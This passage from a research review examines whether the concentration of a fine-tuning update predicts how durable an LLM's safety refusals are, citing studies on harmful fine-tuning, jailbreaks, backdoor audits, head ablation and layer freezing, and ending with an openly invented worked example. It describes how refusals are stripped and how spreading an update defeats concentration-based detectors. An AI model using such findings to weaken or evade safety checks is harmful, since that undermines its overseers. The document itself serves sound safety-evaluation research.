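where ‖A‖ is the square root of A's energy. It is positive when the two updates tend to push the same weights in the same direction. Among Altaf's Qwen runs, two instruction runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.189. An instruction run had a cosine of only 0.006 with a Wikipedia run and 0.003 with a code run, although all three had nearly the same stable rank. Values like 0.189 look small, but two random updates of a matrix with 800,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

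Knowing an update's directions isn't enough, because their signs matter too. Altaf also measured the overlap, ignoring signs, between the 16 strongest output directions of two updates. Two runs on real preferences overlapped by 0.28, and a real run overlapped with the half-reversed control by 0.27. The signed cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs but only 0.001 between one of them and the control. The two real runs shared 16% of their training pairs, which could account for some of their agreement. But two Wikipedia runs that shared only 1% of their data had a cosine of 0.080, so agreement doesn't require much shared data.

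*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, an audit based on signed comparison. It estimates from a model's weights whether fine-tuning taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

1. Starting from the same trusted model, train reference copies on harmful compliance, on refusals, and on harmless tasks. The full set had 16 copies of each kind.
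2. Average the updates within each kind. This reduces whatever is peculiar to a single run.
3. Average the refusal and harmless references to get one non-harmful reference.
4. Fit the unknown update as a mixture of the harmful and non-harmful references, with weights γ_C and γ_N that can't be negative.
5. Report the score γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

If the best fit uses 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.1 of the non-harmful one, the score is 0.75. In tests on fine-tuned copies of four models with seven or eight billion weights, the scores had rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 with the share of harmful examples in the copies' training data.

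Bao and colleagues' matched control comes much closer to testing refusal training than the instruction and preference runs did. They trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests and harmless examples, in the same order and with the same seed. One model in each pair learned from compliant answers to the harmful requests, and the other learned from refusals. The table shows how well three scores separated the two groups. Each value is the chance that a randomly chosen compliant model scores above a randomly chosen refusing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The spectral score uses statistics of the update's singular values.

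| Harmful requests in the training data | TRACE | Size of update | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

When harmful requests made up a small part of the data, the singular values gave almost no information about how the model had learned to respond to them. When harmful requests made up 50% or more, the singular values separated the groups well, which is the best evidence here that spectral measures can respond to safety content. But all the refusals came from eight stock texts, while the compliant answers varied, and learning eight stock texts may produce an unusual update whatever their content. A control with eight stock answers to harmless questions would help to settle this. The updates were also rank-8 LoRA updates, so the spectral score was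 based on at most eight directions per matrix.

TRACE can detect only the kinds of training for which it has references. Bao and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers toxic answers. The original score did worse than guessing, at 0.23. Adding references from backdoored models raised the result to 0.72, still well below the result on the matched test.

Its scores also tended to rise with jailbreak success rates across 300 fine-tuned models, with rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.93 in the four model families. Much of that correlation came from differences between the three kinds of training. After the researchers controlled for the kind and amount of training, the correlations were 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18. These adjusted correlations are the relevant ones for the developer with two safety-trained models, because both models have had the same kind of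 training. To forecast durability, a signed comparison would probably need references from models whose refusals had lasted through further training and from models whose refusals had not. Bao and colleagues did not build such references.

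## Test whether the largest changes are the ones safety depends on

Concentration indices and signed comparisons both describe what training changed. To forecast whether refusals will last, a developer also needs to know which parts of the model refusals depend on and how much later training will disturb those parts. The layers involved can all differ. For example, safety training might change layer 25 most because it taught the model a polite style, while refusals depend mainly on layer 12 and later training on mathematics mostly disturbs layer 18. The refusals would probably survive the mathematics training, but an index over the safety update would not show this because it would mainly reflect the change in layer 25.

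### Change and importance across layers

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) directly compared how much fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations with how much the model depends on them. They fine-tuned four models, the largest being Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. This isn't safety training, but a developer would want to make the same comparison for refusals.

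The researchers measured change by computing the KL divergence between each attention head's pattern before and after fine-tuning, then averaging it within each layer. They measured importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is the signal that one component, such as a head or an MLP, sends to a later one. They masked the words that the answer depended on, recorded how each signal changed, and used gradients to estimate how much that change would weaken the model's preference for the correct answer. A layer's importance was the total score of its edges that ranked among the model's 400 strongest.

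They summarised both lists with normalised entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the layers' shares divided by log L, where L is the number of layers. It is 1 when all layers have equal shares and 0 when one layer holds everything. The entropy of importance was between 0.40 and 0.74, and that of attention change was higher in every model and task. In a model with 32 layers, 0.40 corresponds to 4 effective layers and 0.74 to 13. The amount of change also differed between models, with an average divergence per layer of roughly 7 to 10 in a Llama model with a billion weights but below 1 in Llama-2-7B.

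The gap in entropy partly comes from the method, because the importance scores include only the top 400 edges, while the attention scores include everything. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models kept at least 90% of their performance with only those 400 edges. Corrupting them reduced performance by 79% to 86%. But corrupting 400 random edges also reduced it by 44% to 67%, so the tasks depended on much more than a few important edges.

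Entropy ignores position, so a difference in entropy can't show that the layers that changed differ from the layers that matter. Li and colleagues therefore compared the profiles of change and importance layer by layer. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important, and the researchers conclude that change is only weakly correlated with causal relevance. They base this on the profiles and don't give a correlation coefficient, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the largest change is the most important.

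### A few directions can be enough for refusal

There is good evidence that a small part of a safety-training update can carry refusal. In *LoX* (2025), Perin, Chen and colleagues used DPO to train versions of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety-preference examples. They then added only the strongest few directions of each matrix's update back to the base model. Six directions per matrix were enough to reproduce the full update's refusals on 100 harmful requests for the model trained on the most examples, and three were enough for the other models they tested.

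Those directions held only about 15% to 22% of the update's energy. The paper reports the share of the ten strongest directions as a ratio of matrix norms, and squaring that ratio gives the share of energy. Most of the change was therefore unnecessary for refusing these requests, although it may have mattered for other behaviour.

The same models also provide a small test of the proposal that spread-out updates last longer. Perin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the Llama models on school mathematics, then measured what share of the harmful requests got a fully harmful answer. Before the mathematics training, that share was 0% or 1% for all four.

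| Safety examples | Energy in the ten strongest directions | Harmful answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 19% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 16% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 22% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 15% | 15% |

The rank correlation between concentration and harmful answers is 0.8, in the direction the proposal predicts. But with only four models, one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. The least concentrated update also came from the most safety data, and the amount of data alone could explain its durability. The harmful-answer rates are uncertain too, because the paper gives the rate for the smallest dataset as 33%, 47% and 53% in different places.

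An intervention gives a different answer. LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens the top directions after safety training:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · P_k(ΔW),

where P_k keeps the k strongest directions. With α = 1.25, those directions become 2.25 times as strong, and their energy becomes about five times as large. If six directions began with 12% of the energy, they would end with 41%. LoX therefore makes the update more concentrated, and someone who trusted the index would expect the refusals to become more fragile.

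They became more durable in most tests. For the Llama model with 65,600 safety examples, the rate of harmful answers after training on 100 harmful examples fell from 63% to 9%, and the rate after training on one set of ordinary instructions fell from 52% to 7%. In a Mistral model, the benefit depended on the further training. The rate fell only from 69% to 66% when that training used another set of ordinary instructions, but from 22% to 10% when it used school mathematics and from 37% to 3% when it used ten examples designed to make the model obedient.

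LoX also makes the update larger, so the gain might come from size. To check this, the researchers also scaled up the whole update, which leaves every share unchanged. In the obedience test on the Llama model, doubling the whole update left harmful answers at 85%, about the same as with no edit, while doubling only the strongest 100 directions reduced them to 7%. But with a 50% increase, scaling the whole update worked better, with 51% harmful answers against 77% for scaling only the strongest 100 directions. Results on this test also varied a lot between runs, so it doesn't establish that concentration helps, though it does show that a more concentrated update can last longer.

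Perin and colleagues say that safety is lost because fine-tuning counteracts the strongest safety directions. Their evidence is that these directions' share of the total update falls after fine-tuning. But that share would also fall if fine-tuning left the safety directions untouched and only added change elsewhere. For example, if the part of the update in the safety directions keeps a norm of 4 while the norm of the whole update rises from 10 to 25, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.16. The success of LoX is better evidence that these directions matter.

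### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Refusal can also depend on a small number of attention heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how strongly its output pointed along the refusal direction, then removed the highest-scoring heads. Removing a moderate number of them considerably raised the rate of harmful answers in four chat models. In one example, a Llama 3 model complied with a request it had previously refused after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads.

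The researchers then tried to make the models less dependent on those heads. They trained each model on 256 harmful requests paired with the model's own answers and switched off a random half of the heads at each step. Since any head might be missing, the model had to learn to refuse without relying on particular ones. They also trained on ordinary instructions with all the heads active to preserve the model's other abilities.

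Afterwards, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. The table gives the range of harmful-answer rates across four jailbreak attacks.

| Model | Original | After head dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

These improvements are large, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before. On a test of requests that only look harmful, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 79% to 81% after the training, while the other three models' rates fell slightly. Scores on some tests of general ability fell by a point or two.

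It is less clear that spreading refusal over the heads caused the improvement. The paper compares the new models with the originals, so the gain could come partly from the extra training on 256 harmful requests. A model trained on the same examples with all its heads active would help separate the two explanations. The results also cover only jailbreaks and the removal of heads, so they don't show whether the refusals would last longer under further training.

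Huang and colleagues spread out what refusal depends on but did not measure how concentrated the weight update was. A model can learn to use many existing heads through a narrow update, or to use one head through an update that changes weights throughout the model. Their results therefore support redundancy in the mechanism but do not show whether a low Gini index over ΔW is a sign of it.

The Qwen model also shows that removing components can give misleading results. With 200 heads removed, 46% of its answers began with a statement that the user's meaning was unclear. A safety judge may count such answers as harmless, although removing the heads has impaired the model's comprehension rather than made it safer.

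### Are the strongest directions specific to safety?

If a few directions carry refusal, later training could protect them and leave the rest of the model free to learn. This works only if those directions affect little else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this condition with four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models.

One study took the strongest directions of the update from each base model to its aligned version as a candidate "safety subspace". It then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers. It kept only the part of each new update that lay inside the candidate subspace, or inside a random subspace of the same size. For both kinds of training, the candidate subspace held no more of the update's energy than a random one, but the part it held had more effect on behaviour.

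The table shows this for subspaces with a quarter of the available directions. Each figure is the percentage of the full fine-tuning effect that remained, calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Mathematics gain, candidate | Mathematics gain, random | Added harmfulness, candidate | Added harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
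| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. That describes the two smallest models well. In the three larger ones, the candidate subspace had a clearer advantage for harmfulness than for mathematics, which would fit some specialisation in safety. However, the mathematics gains in those models were small and the scores are rounded to two decimal places, so a difference of 14 percentage points in the table for Qwen2.5 7B corresponds to only 0.01 in the score.

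The next experiment used training data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The researchers removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, hoping to reduce harmfulness without lowering the mathematics score, but both fell together. Removing the candidate subspace lowered the mathematics score faster than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster, so a developer could not have used this filter to remove only the harmfulness from the update.

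They also measured how much the strongest directions of different updates overlapped, and found the largest overlap between the mathematics and harmful updates. If there were a distinct safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both would act on it, in opposite ways. This is weaker evidence, because the mathematics and harmful updates came from the same aligned model and training settings, whereas the developer had produced the alignment update separately. The measure also ignores signs, so it can miss what the model learned, as unsigned overlap did in Altaf's preference runs.

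The last experiment examined activations instead of weights, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, two of harmful prompts and one of mathematics prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently share more of their strongest directions with each other than with the mathematics set. A model could still separate harmful from harmless prompts along one weaker direction, as work on the refusal direction suggests it does.

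The researchers repeated the weight experiments on models they had safety-tuned themselves, partly to isolate safety from other alignment training. But that tuning achieved little, so there was not much safety in those models to locate. On a scale from 1 to 5, it reduced the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74.

These results are compatible with LoX. LoX shows that a few directions are enough to produce refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the directions are used only for safety. Refusal may depend on a direction that the model mostly uses for other things. Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction for activations, where a direction can control refusal without being a separate safety part of the model.

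The two papers also examined subspaces of very different sizes. In Llama 2 7B, a quarter of the directions in a square attention matrix is 1,024, and the smallest subspace in the experiments, at 1%, has 40. LoX needed only three to six directions. If six directions were specific to safety, their effect could be hidden among a thousand others. But strengthening LoX's "safety" directions evidently affected more than safety, since it lowered one Llama model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any further fine-tuning.

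### Small movements in sensitive directions

Knowing which directions refusal depends on still isn't enough to predict what further training will do. The damage also depends on how sensitive the model is to a change in each direction, and on how far the training moves the weights along it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a formula for this. For a small change d in the weights, the loss of an aligned behaviour is approximately

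loss ≈ ½ · dᵀFd,

where F is the Fisher information computed on examples of that behaviour, which is largest in the directions to which the model's answers are most sensitive. Suppose further training moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction with sensitivity 100, and by 1 in a direction with sensitivity 0.01. The losses are 0.5 and 0.005. The smaller movement has 1% of the energy and does 99% of the damage. A concentration index would be dominated by the movement that hardly matters.

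Harmless training often weakens a model's refusals, even though chance alone should rarely move billions of weights along a few sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues attribute this to how the gradient changes during training.

1. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the aligned model, and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short time t, gradient descent has moved the weights by about −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg.
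2. Assume that g has almost no component in the sensitive directions. At first, training seems to leave refusals alone.
3. Assume also that Hg does have a component there. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, and the movement along them grows with t².
4. The loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. If γ is the size of Hg in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, the loss is about γ²t⁴/8.

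Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. If the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would begin sooner, but doubling the time would multiply it by only 4. The later but steeper growth in the first case would explain why refusals can seem stable and then fail quickly, and why a single check at the start of training can be falsely reassuring.

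The fragility result is conditional, although the abstract describes the fragility as intrinsic to gradient descent. The result holds for short times and plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam. It also requires Hg to point into the sensitive directions, which the researchers did not measure because the calculation required too much compute. They also did not test the fourth-power law in their experiments.

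They tested an overlap score, which applies the formula to the weight changes from a finished fine-tuning run. They estimated F from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for explicitly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary data. One exception was a set of ordinary-looking instructions that other researchers had selected because they weaken safety. Fine-tuning on it raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5, but the overlap score was not unusually high. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

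The overlap score still suits the developer with two models better than a concentration index does, because it accounts for both the later training and the model's sensitivity to it. However, it requires a trial run of that training, after which the developer could measure refusals directly. The score would therefore be most useful for explaining a drop in refusals or finding damage that the test prompts miss.

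Harmful training data may affect refusal without the indirect route through H. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on ten harmful examples quickly changed its refusal directions, and that the updates acted on those directions directly. The theory of Springer and colleagues also allows for this case, but the fourth-power law does not apply.

### Protecting one place can move the damage

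If we know which parts of a model refusal depends on, we could try to protect refusal by freezing them during further training. Li and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary tasks. They froze the components that two tasks shared, then trained the model on one of them. In all nine cases, the model did better on the other task than after normal fine-tuning. But freezing any components limits how much a model can change, and they did not compare this with freezing an equal number of unshared components.

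Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a stricter test on refusals in six models from four families. They first used harmful fine-tuning to remove each model's refusals. They then ran the original and damaged models on the same text and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the answer, to see which layers restored refusal. Replacing the activations at an early layer had little effect, but the effect rose sharply at a certain depth, beyond which the replacement restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this change came at about layer 15 of 32.

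They then returned to the original models, froze every layer up to the recovery depth, and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Llama had refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before the training. Afterwards it refused at most 1%, whether or not the layers were frozen. The other five models refused no more than 3% with the layers up to their own recovery depths frozen. Earlier researchers had recommended freezing a band of middle layers in four models. Doing so left refusal between 0% and 19%, no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

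When Lee and colleagues repeated the recovery test on the Llama model with 18 frozen layers, the transition had moved to layers 27 and 28. Some movement was unavoidable, because the frozen layers were identical in the two models and replacing their activations could have no effect. But the training still removed refusal, which was not guaranteed. Refusal had depended on the lower layers in the sense that their original activations could restore it, but further training could still remove it by changing only the higher layers.

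The defence still had some benefit. In all six models, a separate safety judge rated fewer answers as harmful after the restricted training. In OLMo-2-13B, the rate fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the additional safe answers included legal or ethical warnings rather than outright refusals. Freezing also preserved explicit refusals when there was very little harmful data. Llama kept refusing after ten harmful examples, but its refusals had collapsed by 25. When 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, Llama still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%.

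This dependence on the amount of data is hard to reconcile with a single number for how deep safety training is, because the same model, with the same safety update and frozen layers, kept its refusals with one amount of data and lost them with another.

### When the index becomes a target

A developer who believes that spread-out updates are safer may train for a low concentration index, or keep the run with the lowest one. The evidence suggests that the index won't remain informative once developers optimize for a low value.

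We can easily lower a concentration index without changing what refusal depends on. Suppose all of an update's energy lies in one direction, and refusal depends on that direction. If we add 99 equally large changes in directions to which the model is almost insensitive, the effective number of directions rises from 1 to 100. Ordinary behaviour hardly changes, and we can still remove the refusals through the original direction. We would have to choose the added directions carefully, because Altaf's tests showed that a random update of realistic size can ruin a model.

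Concentration can also rise without making refusals less reliable. Perin and colleagues kept only three or six directions per matrix, which discarded most of the update's energy and left an extremely concentrated change, yet the models refused the test requests as reliably as before. When the researchers strengthened those directions instead, concentration also rose, and the refusals usually became more durable. Someone selecting for spread-out updates would have rejected both sets of edited models.

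Penalizing concentration during training can also do harm. In Nakamura's small network, a strong penalty made the safety rule easier to break.

The same weakness affects tools that look for a concentrated harmful update. Lee and colleagues found that removing the two strongest directions of a harmful update restored refusal in four models after short fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training made this repair less effective, and deliberately spreading out the update defeated it. A detector based on the singular values missed most of the failed repairs. Most of these misses came from ordinary runs, so the problem can arise even when the person fine-tuning the model doesn't know about the defence.

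The head-dropout experiment suggests a better training target than the concentration index. It trained the models to refuse with half their heads missing, which rewarded redundancy directly rather than a number that might accompany it. A developer who wants refusals to survive further training could similarly include short runs of that training in the safety procedure and reward the model for still refusing afterwards. Developers should not use the index in the training objective or to choose between runs, because it can help diagnose a model only if nobody has optimised for it.

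## A worked measurement and what may be reported from it

This example and all its numbers are invented. A developer trains a 32-layer base model to refuse harmful requests. Before looking at any weights, the developer chooses as its outcome the refusal rate on 400 new harmful requests after further training on 100, 500 and 2,000 school mathematics problems. The developer keeps both checkpoints in fp32, confirms that the aligned model descends from the base model, and balances the paired matrices so that arbitrary scales don't affect the totals. The unit of measurement is a block of four consecutive layers, which gives eight blocks of equal size.

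The developer also trains a control on harmless requests, with the same base model, optimizer, number of steps and number of answer tokens. The token count is easy to get wrong. Altaf trained the instruction models only on the answers but the Wikipedia and code models on every token, so the runs processed the same number of tokens but computed the loss on different numbers of them.

The table gives each block's share of the update's energy.

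| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.195 | 5.1 |
| Control | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.174 | 5.8 |

In a random update, blocks this large would each hold almost exactly an eighth of the energy, so the effective number of blocks would be 8.0. Both real updates are clearly more concentrated, the safety update more so than the control. Their Lorenz curves don't cross, so Gini and entropy give the same ranking. From these results alone, a developer might report that safety training produces an unusually concentrated update.

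### Second seeds reverse the ranking

The developer repeats both runs with a new random seed, which changes the order of the training examples. The effective number is now 5.6 for safety and 5.3 for the control, so this time the control is more concentrated. The ranges overlap, at 5.1 to 5.6 for safety and 5.3 to 5.8 for the control. The averages for the two kinds of training differ by 0.2, while two runs of the same kind differ by 0.5.

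The developer can report that both kinds of fine-tuning changed the middle blocks of this model most, but no claim about safety follows from this. The safety content might still have an effect too small to detect with two runs of each kind.

Error bars from a single run would not have revealed the problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs differing only in their seed varied by roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. Altaf's intervals are similarly limited because they describe the spread over layers within one run.

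A new fine-tuning seed also leaves the base model unchanged. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, examined how much the base model matters. They took 75 models that other researchers had pretrained, using three seeds for each of 25 datasets, and gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The correlation of these rates across prompts was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data.

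Those results concern behaviour, so we can't infer from them how much a concentration index would vary between pretraining runs. But they are a good reason to name the base checkpoint and limit the claim to it, since few developers can afford to repeat pretraining.

### A control that differs in both seeds

Suppose instead that the control's effective number had been 7.4 with one seed and 7.6 with the other, while the safety runs stayed at 5.1 and 5.6. The gap between the two kinds of training would then be about 2, several times the variation between seeds, so the developer could claim that safety training was more concentrated over blocks than the control training.

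Two seeds are still very few. If the safety content made no difference, the two safety runs would have the lowest two of the four values one time in six by chance. With five runs of each kind, the chance that all the safety runs would fall below all the controls is one in 252. The size of the gap makes chance a less likely explanation here, but more runs would give better evidence.

The developer can't claim that the safety training is shallow, because the index would be the same if the changes had only taught the model a politer tone. The index also doesn't measure directions within a block, since each block contains many matrices with thousands of directions each. And the control may differ from the safety data in more than its subject, for instance if only the refusals reuse stock phrases.

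### Adding an ablation result

To test whether refusal depends on the blocks that changed most, the developer restores the base model's weights in blocks 4 and 5 of the aligned model. This removes 55% of the update's energy. In a separate test, the developer restores the other six blocks, which removes the remaining 45%. With no blocks restored, the aligned model refuses 96% of the harmful requests.

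Suppose refusal falls to 20% after restoring blocks 4 and 5, but only to 90% after restoring the other six. If the model still answers ordinary questions sensibly in both tests, the developer can say that the model's refusals depend mainly on the changes in blocks 4 and 5. This claim is much stronger than the index supports, and it would justify calling the change narrow in the sense of using few layers.

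If the two results were swapped, the index would still be 5.1, but the conclusion would be very different. Most of the update would lie in blocks that refusal hardly needs, and the concentration would mainly reflect something else the model learned.

The details of an intervention can also affect its result. When Li and colleagues masked the input with different tokens, their new rankings of a model's connections correlated with the original ranking at only about 0.71. A report should therefore describe what the researchers removed or restored, and what they put in its place.

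### Adding a durability result

The developer now trains the aligned model on the mathematics problems. Suppose refusal is 94% after 100 problems, 91% after 500 and 88% after 2,000, with similar results across several seeds. The refusals have mostly survived this training, so it would be wrong to call them "easily undone", however concentrated the update is. If refusal had instead fallen to 70%, 40% and 25%, the developer could call the refusals fragile under mathematics training, again without needing the index.

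The early measurements matter because the loss can happen quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a preference-trained Llama 3.1 model at first complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. It complied with 67% after training on 100 harmless instruction examples, and 68% after 5,000. A developer who first tested the model after 5,000 examples would not have seen that almost all of the change happened within the first 100.

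Durability results need several seeds too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that a Llama model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across those runs. The model also lost far less of its safety when they trained it on its own answers than when they trained it on people's answers to the same questions. "Further training on instructions" is therefore too vague a description of a test, because it leaves out where the answers came from.

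The strongest warning comes from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated published tests of two defences meant to survive fine-tuning. For one defence, they used the original code and settings but let the order of the training data vary. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Changing the training software or the learning-rate schedule also weakened the defences.

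Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers state which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand, and they compare this to rating a physical safe as able to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. In the invented example, the equivalent claim is that refusal stayed at or above 88% through 2,000 mathematics problems. Calling a safeguard "durable" without such a condition means little, since Hossain and colleagues found that all 21 open models they tested became harmful under at least one kind of tampering.

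### Concentrated or spread out, durable or fragile

A developer's index and durability result can combine in four ways. The inference under test joins the premise that a concentrated change is easily undone with the rule of trusting the model whose change is more spread out.

| | Refusals last in the named test | Refusals fail in the named test |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated update** | Counts against the premise | Fits the premise, but the control may be just as concentrated |
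| **Spread-out update** | Fits the rule, though something else may have preserved the refusals | Leaves the premise intact but counts against the rule |

Measuring one model can't show that the index predicts anything, because there is no other model to compare it with. Suppose we had 20 safety-trained models, ten with concentrated updates and ten with spread-out ones. If eight in each group were fragile, the index would not help predict fragility, even though eight models would be both concentrated and fragile. If eight of the concentrated models and three of the spread-out ones were fragile, the index would help predict the result of that fragility test.

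Real cases already fall outside the two cells that the inference favours. Perin and colleagues made updates more concentrated and the refusals usually lasted longer. Nakamura's small networks with an effective-rank ratio of 0.40 included both robust and brittle ones. At one intermediate setting, networks that had lost 80 of their 128 directions followed the safety rule 68% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over three seeds. The ratio itself had a standard deviation of only 0.01. An index can therefore be very stable between seeds while the behaviour it is supposed to predict is not. (Nakamura tested the removal of directions, so these networks don't show what further training would do.)

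### A positive result and its limits

The best evidence that the shape of an update can predict behaviour may justify only a narrow claim. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRA updates to one Llama model with three billion weights. Some came from ordinary supervised training, and others from DPO with reversed preferences, which taught the model to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. Paul trained a classifier to recognise the reversed-preference updates from their size, shape and directions. Across 24 updates, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

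The same classifier failed completely on updates that Paul built from activation differences instead of training, rating each as less altered than every DPO update. Even among the 24 updates, the ordinary ones all came from supervised training and the altered ones from DPO, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the training method.

Paul's result also can't be credited to concentration alone. According to one passage, shape measures such as stable rank perfectly separated the two kinds of reversed preference among six updates. But according to another, Paul added the direction measures because size and shape had not been enough in a pilot. The evidence supports only the claim that a combined score tracked harmful compliance among these updates to this model.

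### What to report

Altaf recommends reporting the value on noise, the precision check, the ancestry check and a control without alignment content. A claim about safety also needs a behavioural outcome and an intervention. The table shows the full checklist, filled in for the version of the invented example in which the control differed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Refusal rate on 400 new harmful requests, before and after 100, 500 and 2,000 mathematics problems |
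| Unit | Eight equal blocks of four layers, with no frozen weights |
| Index and order | Effective number at order 2, computed on energies |
| Precision | fp32 before and after training, with the share of unchanged weights |
| Prompt format | The aligned model's chat template in every refusal test |
| Noise value | 8.0 |
| Control value | 7.4 and 7.6, from harmless requests with matched steps and answer tokens |
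| Seeds | Two for each kind of training, with safety values of 5.1 and 5.6, all from one named base checkpoint |
| Intervention | Refusal after restoring blocks 4 and 5, and after restoring the other six |

The outcome entry should name the test set and the judge, because harmfulness measures agree only moderately. In Hossain and colleagues' tampering experiments, the main score correlated with three alternatives at 0.54 to 0.71. The order of the index also changes the result. The first safety run has 6.2 effective blocks at order 1, 5.1 at order 2 and 3.3 at infinite order. A developer who tried several indices or units should list them all. Altaf made about thirty comparisons of edited models and notes that one interval just excluding zero would be expected by chance alone.

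Prompt format belongs on the list even when the index uses only weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested a model that seemed to have lost its knowledge of dangerous biology. It scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing, but above 45% when they put the questions in the chat template and read the answers from its full text output.

Suppose the developer has the index values in the table but has not yet run the ablation or durability tests. Only the first of these three sentences is justified.

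- "In this base model, the safety updates were more concentrated over eight blocks than the control updates (effective numbers of 5.1 and 5.6, against 7.4 and 7.6)." This names the unit and the comparison, and claims nothing about behaviour.
- "Safety training is shallow, because it changed only about five of the eight blocks." Training changed all eight blocks. An effective number of 5.1 describes how unevenly it did so, and the developer hasn't tested which blocks refusal depends on.
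- "A model with a more spread-out update will keep its refusals better under further training." The developer hasn't given any model further training, and a forecast like this would need durability results from many models with different index values.
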